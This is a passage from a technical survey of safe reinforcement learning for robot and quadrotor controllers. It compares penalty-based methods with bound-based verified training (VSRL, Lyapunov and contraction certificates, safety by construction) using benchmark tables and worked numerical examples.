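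The multiplier keeps growing until the cost drops below the limit, and by then it is so large that the controller becomes overcautious. The multiplier then shrinks, and the cost climbs past the limit again. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognized this as the behavior of an integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. They added a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to rising cost. With a cost limit of 25 and a proportional coefficient of 0.1, a fall in cost from 40 to 30 lowers the proportional term from 1.5 to 0.5, so the penalty eases before the cost reaches the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards fairly high over a wide range of the integral coefficient $K_I$.

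Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update instead. It maximizes the estimated reward, subject to the cost limit, within a "trust region" of policies that differ from the current one by at most $\delta$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

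where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C$. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also estimates costs from samples.

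CAP (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*) learns a model of the dynamics and adds $\kappa u$ to each predicted cost, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty. The scale $\kappa$ rises when the real cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty keeps every policy during training within the limit, with high probability. However, this penalty can be so large that no policy's penalized cost stays within the limit. In a grid world with 100 states and 4 actions, at 95% confidence for a single policy, $u$ falls below 1 only after about 130 visits to every state-action pair. On larger problems, CAP uses a heuristic penalty without the guarantee.

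RESPO, from Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learns the probability $\phi(s)$ that the controller will ever violate the constraint after starting from state $s$:

$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb 1[s \text{ is unsafe}],\; \mathbb E\,\phi(s')\big\}.$$

A safe state $s$ has a value of 0.01 if the next state $s'$ is equally likely to have a value of 0 or 0.02. Training maximizes reward where the controller can avoid violations and minimizes total cost where it can't. A network learns the "reachability estimate" $\phi$ from samples, so $\phi$ is not a sound bound. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that $\phi$ is learned on a slower schedule than the policy, and that convergence is guaranteed only to a locally optimal policy.

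### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a controller crashes in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and each crash is assigned a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.001 per run, well below a limit of 0.01, so the multiplier falls and training puts less weight on safety. But the controller fails a worst-case requirement, because at least one allowed run ends in a crash.

In principle, setting the limit to zero removes most of this difference. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains that because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. But the multiplier can then only rise, so the result is very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value.

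Samples also can't confirm that the cost is zero. The controller in the example has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash, and it takes about 3,000 crash-free runs to rule out a crash rate this high with 95% confidence. During training, a batch of 20 runs contains no crash 98% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, and the batch gives no gradient for avoiding the crash. A sound upper bound on the violation stays positive until the controller is provably safe, although the bound's gradient may be poor.

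Most research sets a positive limit on the average safety cost, such as 25 on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Individual episodes can far exceed such a limit even when the average is below it. In a test from *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car trained with a PID multiplier had an average cost of 13.7, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more and the worst hundredth had costs of 83 or more. The paper's own method reduced the average to 0.22, with a 99th percentile of zero. The remaining cost must therefore come from at most 1% of episodes, which averaged at least 22 each.

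### VSRL's benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with five penalty-based methods in 2024. PPO-Lag adds a plain multiplier to the PPO algorithm, and PPO-PID adds a PID-controlled one. MBPPO trains a constrained version of PPO in a learned model. The other two methods are CAP and RESPO.

A verifier computes the first two metrics, which are the verified horizon in steps and, in parentheses, the share of the initial set verified over VSRL's full horizon.

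| Method | Lane following | Vehicle avoidance | 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 7 (98.6%) | 6 (72.8%) | 5 (0%) | 3 (0%) | 3 (0%) |
| PPO-PID | 8 (88.5%) | 6 (72.0%) | 4 (0%) | 2 (0%) | 3 (0%) |
| CAP | 7 (99.5%) | 13 (73.3%) | 3 (0%) | 8 (57.1%) | 4 (0%) |
| MBPPO | 8 (99.7%) | 6 (82.6%) | 9 (58.9%) | 4 (0%) | 1 (41.1%) |
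| RESPO | 7 (99.8%) | 9 (74.5%) | 14 (60.4%) | 6 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| VSRL | 80 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 15 (100%) |

The difference between 80 and 8 steps in lane following exaggerates VSRL's advantage. The verifier could prove RESPO safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the initial set, but a single region that fails at step 8 limits the verified horizon to 7. On the quadrotors, the difference is much larger, and the verifier often couldn't prove safety over the full horizon from any part of the initial set.

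The third metric, empirical safety, is the percentage of simulated runs that stayed safe, out of 10 million started from states sampled from the initial set. The first number covers the horizon VSRL verified, and the second covers the full 500-step episode. Wu and colleagues rounded these percentages down, so 99.9% means at least one violation occurred.

| Method | Lane following | Vehicle avoidance | 2D quadrotor, fixed | 2D quadrotor, moving | 3D quadrotor |
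|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 99.9 / 99.9 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 83.4 / 83.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 85.2 / 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 99.9 / 99.9 | 89.4 / 89.4 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 89.4 / 88.3 |
| CAP | 99.9 / 99.9 | 89.5 / 89.5 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 99.2 / 99.2 | 63.6 / 59.2 |
| MBPPO | 99.9 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 94.2 | 99.9 / 84.5 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 75.4 / 73.1 |
| RESPO | 99.9 / 99.9 | 89.6 / 89.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.1 / 99.1 | 65.7 / 21.3 |
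| VSRL | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

VSRL had no violations in any task. If the starts are independent random draws, 10 million runs without a violation imply a violation rate below about 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. This statistical bound covers the whole episode, while the proofs cover only 3% to 16% of it.

The last metric is the average reward over 10 episodes, with its standard deviation:

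| Method | Lane following | Vehicle avoidance | 2D quadrotor, fixed | 2D quadrotor, moving | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 326 ± 6 | 303 ± 12 | 405 ± 30 | 371 ± 7 | 132 ± 11 |
| PPO-PID | 327 ± 6 | 287 ± 22 | 411 ± 25 | 371 ± 5 | 145 ± 12 |
| CAP | 357 ± 4 | 393 ± 35 | 393 ± 12 | 362 ± 3 | 141 ± 11 |
| MBPPO | 382 ± 5 | 375 ± 10 | 399 ± 11 | 374 ± 6 | 132 ± 9 |
| RESPO | 383 ± 7 | 391 ± 20 | 339 ± 19 | 373 ± 6 | 79 ± 8 |
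| VSRL | 214 ± 5 | 401 ± 4 | 401 ± 20 | 364 ± 4 | 122 ± 14 |

In lane following, VSRL earned 44% less reward than RESPO. The reward depends on how close the car is to the center of the lane and to a target speed. The car starts almost stationary, so slow acceleration may explain the lower reward, although Wu and colleagues don't give a cause. VSRL had the highest reward in vehicle avoidance, but its lead of 8 points over CAP is small compared with the variation between CAP's episodes. On the 3D quadrotor, VSRL earned 16% less reward than PPO-PID, which was unsafe from nearly 12% of starting states.

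### What the low verified scores mean

Comparing the verified and empirical safety scores helps show whether proofs failed because the controller is unsafe or because the bounds are loose. In vehicle avoidance, the verifier could not prove MBPPO safe from 17.4% of the initial set, and sampling found violations from 5.8% of it, so unsafe behavior accounts for at least a third of the failed proofs. For PPO-PID on the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, the verifier could not prove any of the initial set safe over 50 steps, but only 0.7% of sampled starts led to a violation. Some cells of the initial set probably contained an unsafe start, which made a proof impossible, but loose bounds likely explain most of the failures.

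The 3D quadrotor results are further evidence that the verified score measures danger poorly. PPO-PID stayed safe for 15 steps from 89.4% of starting states and MBPPO from 75.4%, yet the verifier proved 0% of the initial set safe for PPO-PID and 41.1% for MBPPO. None of the five methods trains a controller to be easy to verify, so it isn't surprising that their controllers are hard to verify.

VSRL also had several advantages. It used the same small ReLU model of the dynamics that the verifier used, while a method such as PPO-Lag needs only samples. It also started from a controller that a safe reinforcement learning algorithm had already trained, then trained it further. In lane following, this extra training included a large penalty for unsafe states. Wu and colleagues don't report giving a baseline the same extra training and penalty without the bound term, which would show how much of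 the perfect empirical record comes from the bounds.

The extra controllers matter less. Even with a single controller, VSRL verified a larger share of the initial set on every task than any baseline did, though that share reached 100% only in lane following.

The reported standard deviations describe variation between episodes, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* later compared camera-based controllers. It kept only RESPO from these baselines and added VSRL and SAC-RCBF, which builds a safety filter into training. That paper shares two researchers with VSRL and again compares a method trained for verification with some that were not, so its favorable result doesn't independently confirm the 2024 result.

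### Penalty methods since the benchmark

Wagner and colleagues tested ten established methods with a cost limit of zero on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the update can improve the reward. CPO, by contrast, doesn't use the reward whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit and can't get back under it in one update.

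The table gives the share of episodes without any violation, followed by the average reward when unsafe episodes count as zero:

| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% / 7.5 | 47% / 1.3 | 45% / 1.2 | 58% / 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 79% / 0.09 | 75% / 0.23 | 60% / 72 |
| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 86% / −1.3 | 82% / −0.73 | 100% / 880 |
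| SB-TRPO | 99% / 7.5 | 68% / 1.6 | 66% / 1.4 | 100% / 860 |

On the two Goal tasks, where a robot must reach targets among many hazards, SB-TRPO completed only about two-thirds of episodes safely. CPO was safer but earned a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the controller is in use. On the easier tasks, raising the baselines' cost limit to 15 made the baselines less safe without improving their rewards much.

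Other recent work focuses on the multiplier. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance depends strongly on the multiplier's value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced the PID rule with a controller designed to reject disturbances, which cut violations by up to 74%. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian and uses it to guide a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. The method met its cost limits on every task tested. Both methods improve average safety, but meeting a cost limit doesn't prove anything about the worst run.

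### Models, scale and exploration

A penalty method can treat the system as a black box. It needs a simulator or a robot, a reward and a signal for constraint violations. A bound needs equations or a network that the verifier can analyze. However, the bound-based training of Kong and colleagues needs no sampled trajectories once it has the equations.

Penalty methods handle large inputs better because they don't have to propagate a set of states. The Safety Gymnasium tasks have up to 88 state variables, including distance readings from a simulated laser scanner, and CAP also handles tasks where the controller takes images as input. VSRL's largest system had 12 state variables, and its proofs for that system covered only 15 steps. Reachability engines can bound larger systems, such as DiffReach's group of quadrotors with 72 state variables, but that test didn't involve training a controller.

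A Lagrangian penalty adds little computation to ordinary reinforcement learning, usually just the multiplier and a second network that predicts future cost. Its main requirement is a lot of data. Wagner and colleagues used 20 million time steps per training run, which would take 111 hours on a robot that acts 50 times per second. VSRL instead has to compute bounds for many regions over several steps of the closed loop at each update. Wu and colleagues did this on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, but their dynamics networks were very small.

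Safety during training is a separate issue. If a Lagrangian method learns on a real robot, the robot may break the limit many times before the multiplier is large enough. CPO and CAP try to prevent this, while Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation. Training on bounds in a model also avoids real crashes, but it doesn't make the intermediate controllers safe. Using one of them to collect data on the real system requires a proof for that controller that allows for model error.

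### Why training often combines the two

A sampled penalty and a bound each cover some cases that the other misses. In VSRL's two-dimensional quadrotor tasks, the bound covers every start in the initial set, but only for the first second, while sampled episodes run for nine seconds longer. The bound can therefore reveal a rare early collision that the samples miss, and the samples can reveal that a maneuver that is safe for the first second leads to a later crash.

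The two also help at different stages of training. Pretraining on samples gives the bounds a better starting point, and once the bound penalty reaches zero, the sampled loss continues to improve the reward. The bound penalty becomes positive again if one of these improvements makes the proof fail.

Training can also combine sampled rewards and bounds without a safety constraint. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) trains a controller for the simulated robot HalfCheetah using PPO with a penalty on the interval width of the commands. The controller has 17 inputs and earned a reward of 4,339. Albool and Shoukry then computed which states lead to a chosen target set, but only for a linearized version of the closed loop, which they compared with the original simulator in experiments.

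Another option is to train with ordinary reinforcement learning and use a safety filter to provide the guarantee. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a backup policy to steer the system into a small region around an equilibrium, where a linear controller has a safety certificate. The filter extends this guarantee to states from which the backup policy can reach the region safely. The backup policy itself doesn't need a certificate, and the method avoids computing an explicit certificate for the whole state space, which scales poorly with dimension.

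## What is proved when training ends?

Unlike a safety filter, which comes with its own certificate, a controller trained on bounds still needs one after training. The final training loss usually doesn't provide it.

### Why a low loss is not yet a proof

A weighted penalty doesn't strictly enforce safety, and some training runs bound only small boxes around sampled initial states, which can leave almost all of the initial set unchecked. If the set has six dimensions and each box is a tenth as wide as the set in each dimension, one box covers a millionth of the volume, and 1,000 boxes cover at most 0.1% of it.

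Averaging can hide failures even when the boxes cover the whole region of interest. In the Lyapunov training described earlier, Shi and colleagues minimize the average violation over such boxes. Training for their largest quadrotor task ended with 20.4 million boxes, so a single box with a violation of 1 would raise the average by only 0.00000005. About 6% of the boxes, or 1.2 million, still lacked a proof.

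The weights also change while the program computes the loss. Each update uses 30,000 boxes, so one pass over 20.4 million boxes takes about 680 updates. By the end of the pass, the first bounds apply to old weights, and later updates can introduce violations in boxes that passed earlier.

### The final check

With the weights frozen, the final check bounds the behavior from every state in the initial set, as Wu and colleagues do after their curriculum. The verifier splits any piece of this set that fails, and the proof is complete only when all pieces pass.

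Shi and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for this step. It normally starts from the whole region and does its own splitting, but they modified it to start from the boxes left over from training.

| System | Boxes after training | Passed without more splitting | Check from scratch | Check from training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 68 s | 2.7 s |
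| 2D quadrotor, known state | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 144 s | 49 s |
| 2D quadrotor, estimated state | 20.4 million | 94.0% | unfinished after 12 hours | 0.8 hours |

Every controller eventually passed verification, but the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion pieces for the last one. Its short verification time therefore depends on reusing the boxes as well as on training with bounds. Training on bounds was faster than training on counterexamples for the pendulum (1.7 minutes instead of 8.4) but much slower for both quadrotors. With bounds, training and verification together took 2.8 hours instead of 9.0 for the quadrotor with an estimated state, but 1.5 hours instead of 1.2 for the one with a known state.

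Shi and colleagues suggest training further if the final check fails, although they acknowledge that some systems may have too many dimensions for verification to succeed.

### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers, and this can invalidate a proof. The verifier may round its bounds in the wrong direction, for example by turning an upper bound slightly above zero into exactly zero. Outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, prevents this. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited rounding errors to find inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims, and to construct networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

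The deployed controller also rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers usually bound an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. In a deployed network, the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, in double precision with rounding down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the proof would still be about the ideal network.

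Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested with classifiers that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. An ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such a trigger, and a safety margin can cover its rounding errors. When a neuron adds $n$ terms in any order, the error is at most about $(n-1)u$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. For 64 terms no larger than 1, that is 0.00024. A verifier could widen its bounds on each sum by this amount, as it would for any other disturbance. For the sum with $2^{53}$ above, the allowance would be larger than 1, so a proof that depended on the result would correctly fail.

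This allowance is crude, and the errors from many layers add up. Szász and colleagues argue that sound bounds on a deployed network are much harder to compute than bounds on the ideal one. They mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

### From a finite horizon to no time limit

A proof for 50 steps doesn't cover step 51, and adding more steps only moves the limit.

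A proof without a time limit needs a set that the system cannot leave. Let $S$ be a set of states, and let $\hat F(S)$ be a sound bound on the next state from anywhere in $S$, under every allowed disturbance. Suppose that

$$\hat F(S) \subseteq S.$$

If the state is in $S$ at step $t$, then it is in $\hat F(S)$ at step $t+1$, and therefore still in $S$. The same argument applies at every later step, so a system that starts in $S$ stays there forever. If $S$ also avoids the unsafe set, the system is safe forever. Chaudhury and colleagues use their invariance loss to look for a box of this kind.

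This argument requires only a one-step bound, so errors can't build up over time. It can also extend a finite-horizon proof. If the bounds avoid the unsafe set for 50 steps and the box for step 50 lies inside $S$, a system that starts in the original initial set stays safe forever.

The one-step bound still has to be tight enough for an interval to pass. Suppose the system is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t$, with the command $u_t = -0.5x_t$ and a disturbance $d_t$ of at most 0.1 in either direction. From the interval $[-w, w]$, the next state lies within $0.5w + 0.1$ of zero, so every interval with $w \ge 0.2$ passes. Naive interval arithmetic gives $1.5w + 0.1$, which is larger than $w$ for every $w$, so no interval passes even though the system is stable.

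The shape of the set matters too. Suppose a system rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 80% of its length at each step. A square with half-width 1 becomes a diamond whose corners are 1.13 from the center, outside the original square. A disk of any size around the same center becomes a smaller disk inside the original. The shape can also be learned during training instead of chosen in advance, by learning a function $V$ and using the set of states where $V$ is below a threshold.

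### Lyapunov training and the certified region

Shi and colleagues' Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Within a region of interest $B$, they require every state $x$ with $V(x) < \rho$ to satisfy

$$V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^+ \in B,$$

where $x^+$ is the next state and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The first condition keeps the state below the threshold and brings it closer to the target. With $\kappa = 0.1$, for example, $V$ falls by at least 65% in ten steps. The second condition is necessary because $V$ might also be small outside $B$, where nobody has checked the first condition.

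These conditions prove that a system starting in the certified region, where $V(x) < \rho$, stays there and converges to the target. They prove that it avoids obstacles only if the region excludes them.

Based on the published sizes, the certified region fills 88% of the region of interest for the pendulum with large torque, but only 1.0% for the quadrotor with a known state and 0.11% for the one with an estimated state. For the quadrotors, the loss term that rewards a large region applied whenever fewer than 10% of random samples from the region of interest fell inside the certified region. Both quadrotors still ended up far below that target, which shows that the penalty does not guarantee the target will be met.

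However, the task with an estimated state has eight variables, four for the state and four for the estimation errors, so a box with 0.11% of the region's volume can still be 43% as wide as the region in every direction. Likewise, the 164-fold gain in volume over the controller trained on counterexamples corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

### Contraction training

A contraction proof shows that the distance between two trajectories shrinks over time. For a one-variable system $\dot x = f(x)$, the gap between two nearby states changes at a rate of $f'(x)$ times the gap. If $f'(x)$ is at most $-c$ everywhere between them, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. With more variables, a second network learns a metric, a measure of distance that varies with place and direction. A symmetric matrix built from the metric and the derivatives of the closed loop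 must then have no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region.

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, divides the region into boxes and uses IBP to bound each entry of the matrix. He then builds a single matrix $G$ for each box from the upper bounds on the diagonal entries and the largest absolute values of the others. If $G$ has no positive eigenvalue, neither does the original matrix anywhere in the box. The loss adds up the positive eigenvalues over all boxes:

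$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\text{boxes } i} \sum_j \max\big(0, \lambda_j(G^i)\big).$$

The boxes cover the whole region and the loss contains no task term, so a loss of zero is itself a proof, apart from rounding errors.

Davydov tested this on an inverted pendulum with 256 boxes. Training started with a region of angles within 1.8 degrees of upright and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. After 20,000 epochs, the region covered angles up to 160 degrees on either side and angular speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The derivation sets the contraction rate $c$ to zero for simplicity, in which case the proof shows only that distances do not grow.

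The pendulum also avoids the method's main weakness, which is that replacing the off-diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix with their absolute values can change its eigenvalues. This doesn't happen with a 2×2 matrix, but it can with three or more variables. For example, a 3×3 matrix filled with $-1$ has no positive eigenvalue, but changing its off-diagonal entries to $+1$ gives it one.

A few months later, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, removed this weakness. An exact check has to find the worst case over all matrices whose entries lie in given intervals. Trying both ends of every interval would take $2^{n^2}$ combinations, which for ten variables is more than $10^{30}$. An older theorem reduces this to $2^n$. For a vector $v$ and an interval matrix with center $A^c$ and radius $A^\Delta$,

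$$v^\top A v \;\le\; v^\top A^c v + |v|^\top A^\Delta |v|.$$

The absolute values depend only on the signs of the entries of $v$. Ten variables give 1,024 sign patterns, and the program can check the corresponding matrices in parallel on a GPU.

They also rearranged the condition to reduce the dependency problem. In a one-variable example, the two forms are equal, but interval arithmetic bounds the usual form by $[-5.75, 1.5]$ and the rearranged one by $[-5, 0]$, and only the second bound proves contraction.

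The main test was a quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity, three angles and the thrust. The controller and the metric each used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and CROWN-style linear bounds replaced IBP. Training enlarged the region in 100 stages, moving to the next stage whenever the loss reached zero. Each stage's region was divided into 100 boxes along two of the angles. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds of compilation. The final region extends 10 units from the center in each position coordinate.

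The proof shows that distances shrink at a rate of at least 0.1, which halves them in at most about seven time units. It doesn't show that the quadrotor stays in the region, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning and following the target path. Harapanahalli and colleagues list invariance and limits on the control inputs as future work.

The guarantee for tracking a target path requires a tube around the path to fit inside the region. A simpler test in the paper uses a ball of radius $\bar R$ that fits around every point on the path. With this test, the guarantee covers starts within $\bar R/\sqrt{50}$ of the path's first point, or 14% of the radius. The region extends only 0.39 radians to either side for two of the angles, so the guaranteed starting distance is at most about 0.06. Measuring distance with the learned metric may give a larger range, but many of the simulations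 started several units away, so the evidence for good behavior from those starts is mostly empirical.

### Adversarial training can also enlarge the region

A controller can have a large certified region without bounds in its training loss. For example, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (April 2026) trains only on individual states and uses α,β-CROWN afterward.

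The set where the storage function $V$ is at most $\rho$ has to be invariant, by the same induction as above. The loss penalizes violations at random states and at the worst states that an attack can find, and it rewards a larger set. When the attack finds no violation for several consecutive epochs, the program simulates trajectories from a larger box and extends the training region to include those that converge. After training, the verifier searches for the largest $\rho$ for which its proof succeeds.

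Two experiments used a pendulum with limited torque. In one, a disturbance of up to 10% of the torque limit acted on the pendulum. In the other, the actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in terms of angle and angular speed:

| | Disturbance | Uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|
| Initial controller, older verification method | 0.16 | 0.80 |
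| Initial controller, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Trained storage function, initial controller | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

In the first experiment, the certified area grew 78-fold overall, but changing the verifier increased it 51-fold before any training. The older method replaces the sine, the torque limit and the network's activations with quadratic inequalities, which allow much behavior that the real system cannot produce. Training then increased the area by another 52%. Most of this increase came from training the storage function, since training the controller as well added only 16% to what training the storage function alone achieved.

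After adversarial training, the attack found no violations over an area of 13.1, and the verifier could certify 12.5, so the gap between apparent and provable safety was small in this case. Training took 6 minutes and the final check took 26.

There was no controller trained on bounds to compare with, and the system had only four state variables, two of them inside the controller. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the system matters. For their pendulum with large torque, the verifier needed only 33 seconds to check a controller trained on counterexamples, though its certified region was less than half as large as the one from training on bounds. The difference in verification time was much larger for the quadrotors. On a small system, a good verifier can apparently make up for training without bounds.

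### Safety by construction

Another approach makes it impossible for training to produce an unsafe controller. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On each piece of the state space, its command is $Kx + b$ for some fixed $K$ and $b$. Before training, their program works out which values of $K$ and $b$ are safe in each part of the state space:

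1. Divide the state space into cells, and divide the possible values of $K$ and $b$ into groups.
2. For each cell and group, bound the next state for every state in the cell and every controller in the group.
3. Mark a cell as unsafe if every group might lead from it to an obstacle or another unsafe cell. Repeat until no new cells qualify.

The result is a finite abstraction, a graph that covers everything the real system could do. Each remaining cell has at least one group that is certain to lead to another remaining cell. Together these cells form an invariant set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

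Training then fits a small network for each remaining cell by imitation or reinforcement learning. Afterward, a projection makes the smallest change to the network's last layer that gives every linear piece in the cell an allowed $K$ and $b$. For example, if the allowed gains are between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$ and the trained pieces have gains of $-0.7$ and $-0.5$, multiplying the last layer by 0.85 gives $-0.595$ and $-0.425$, which are both allowed. The hidden layers don't change, so $K$ and $b$ depend linearly on the last layer's weights, and the projection is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

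The projected controller is safe no matter how badly training went, but it may not reach the goal. For each cell, Sun and Shoukry choose a group that is likely to make progress, then verify the trained networks and retrain any that fall short. In simulation, a wheeled robot with three state variables avoided every obstacle and reached the goal. Sun and Shoukry also tested ordinary imitation networks trained on the same data, the largest of which had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and could always find starting states that led to a collision. They also used their method to drive a small physical car around a track for several laps, after adding a bounded disturbance to the model to account for its errors.

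Each bound behind the guarantee has to cover every controller in a group, so it is looser than a bound on a single trained network. The program may therefore reject cells that a specific controller could handle safely.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with dimension. In a scaling test on a simple linear system, going from 2 to 10 dimensions increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to build the graph from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. The number of cells only doubled with each added dimension, so the grid must have been extremely coarse. A grid with ten cells along each axis would have 10 billion cells in ten dimensions.
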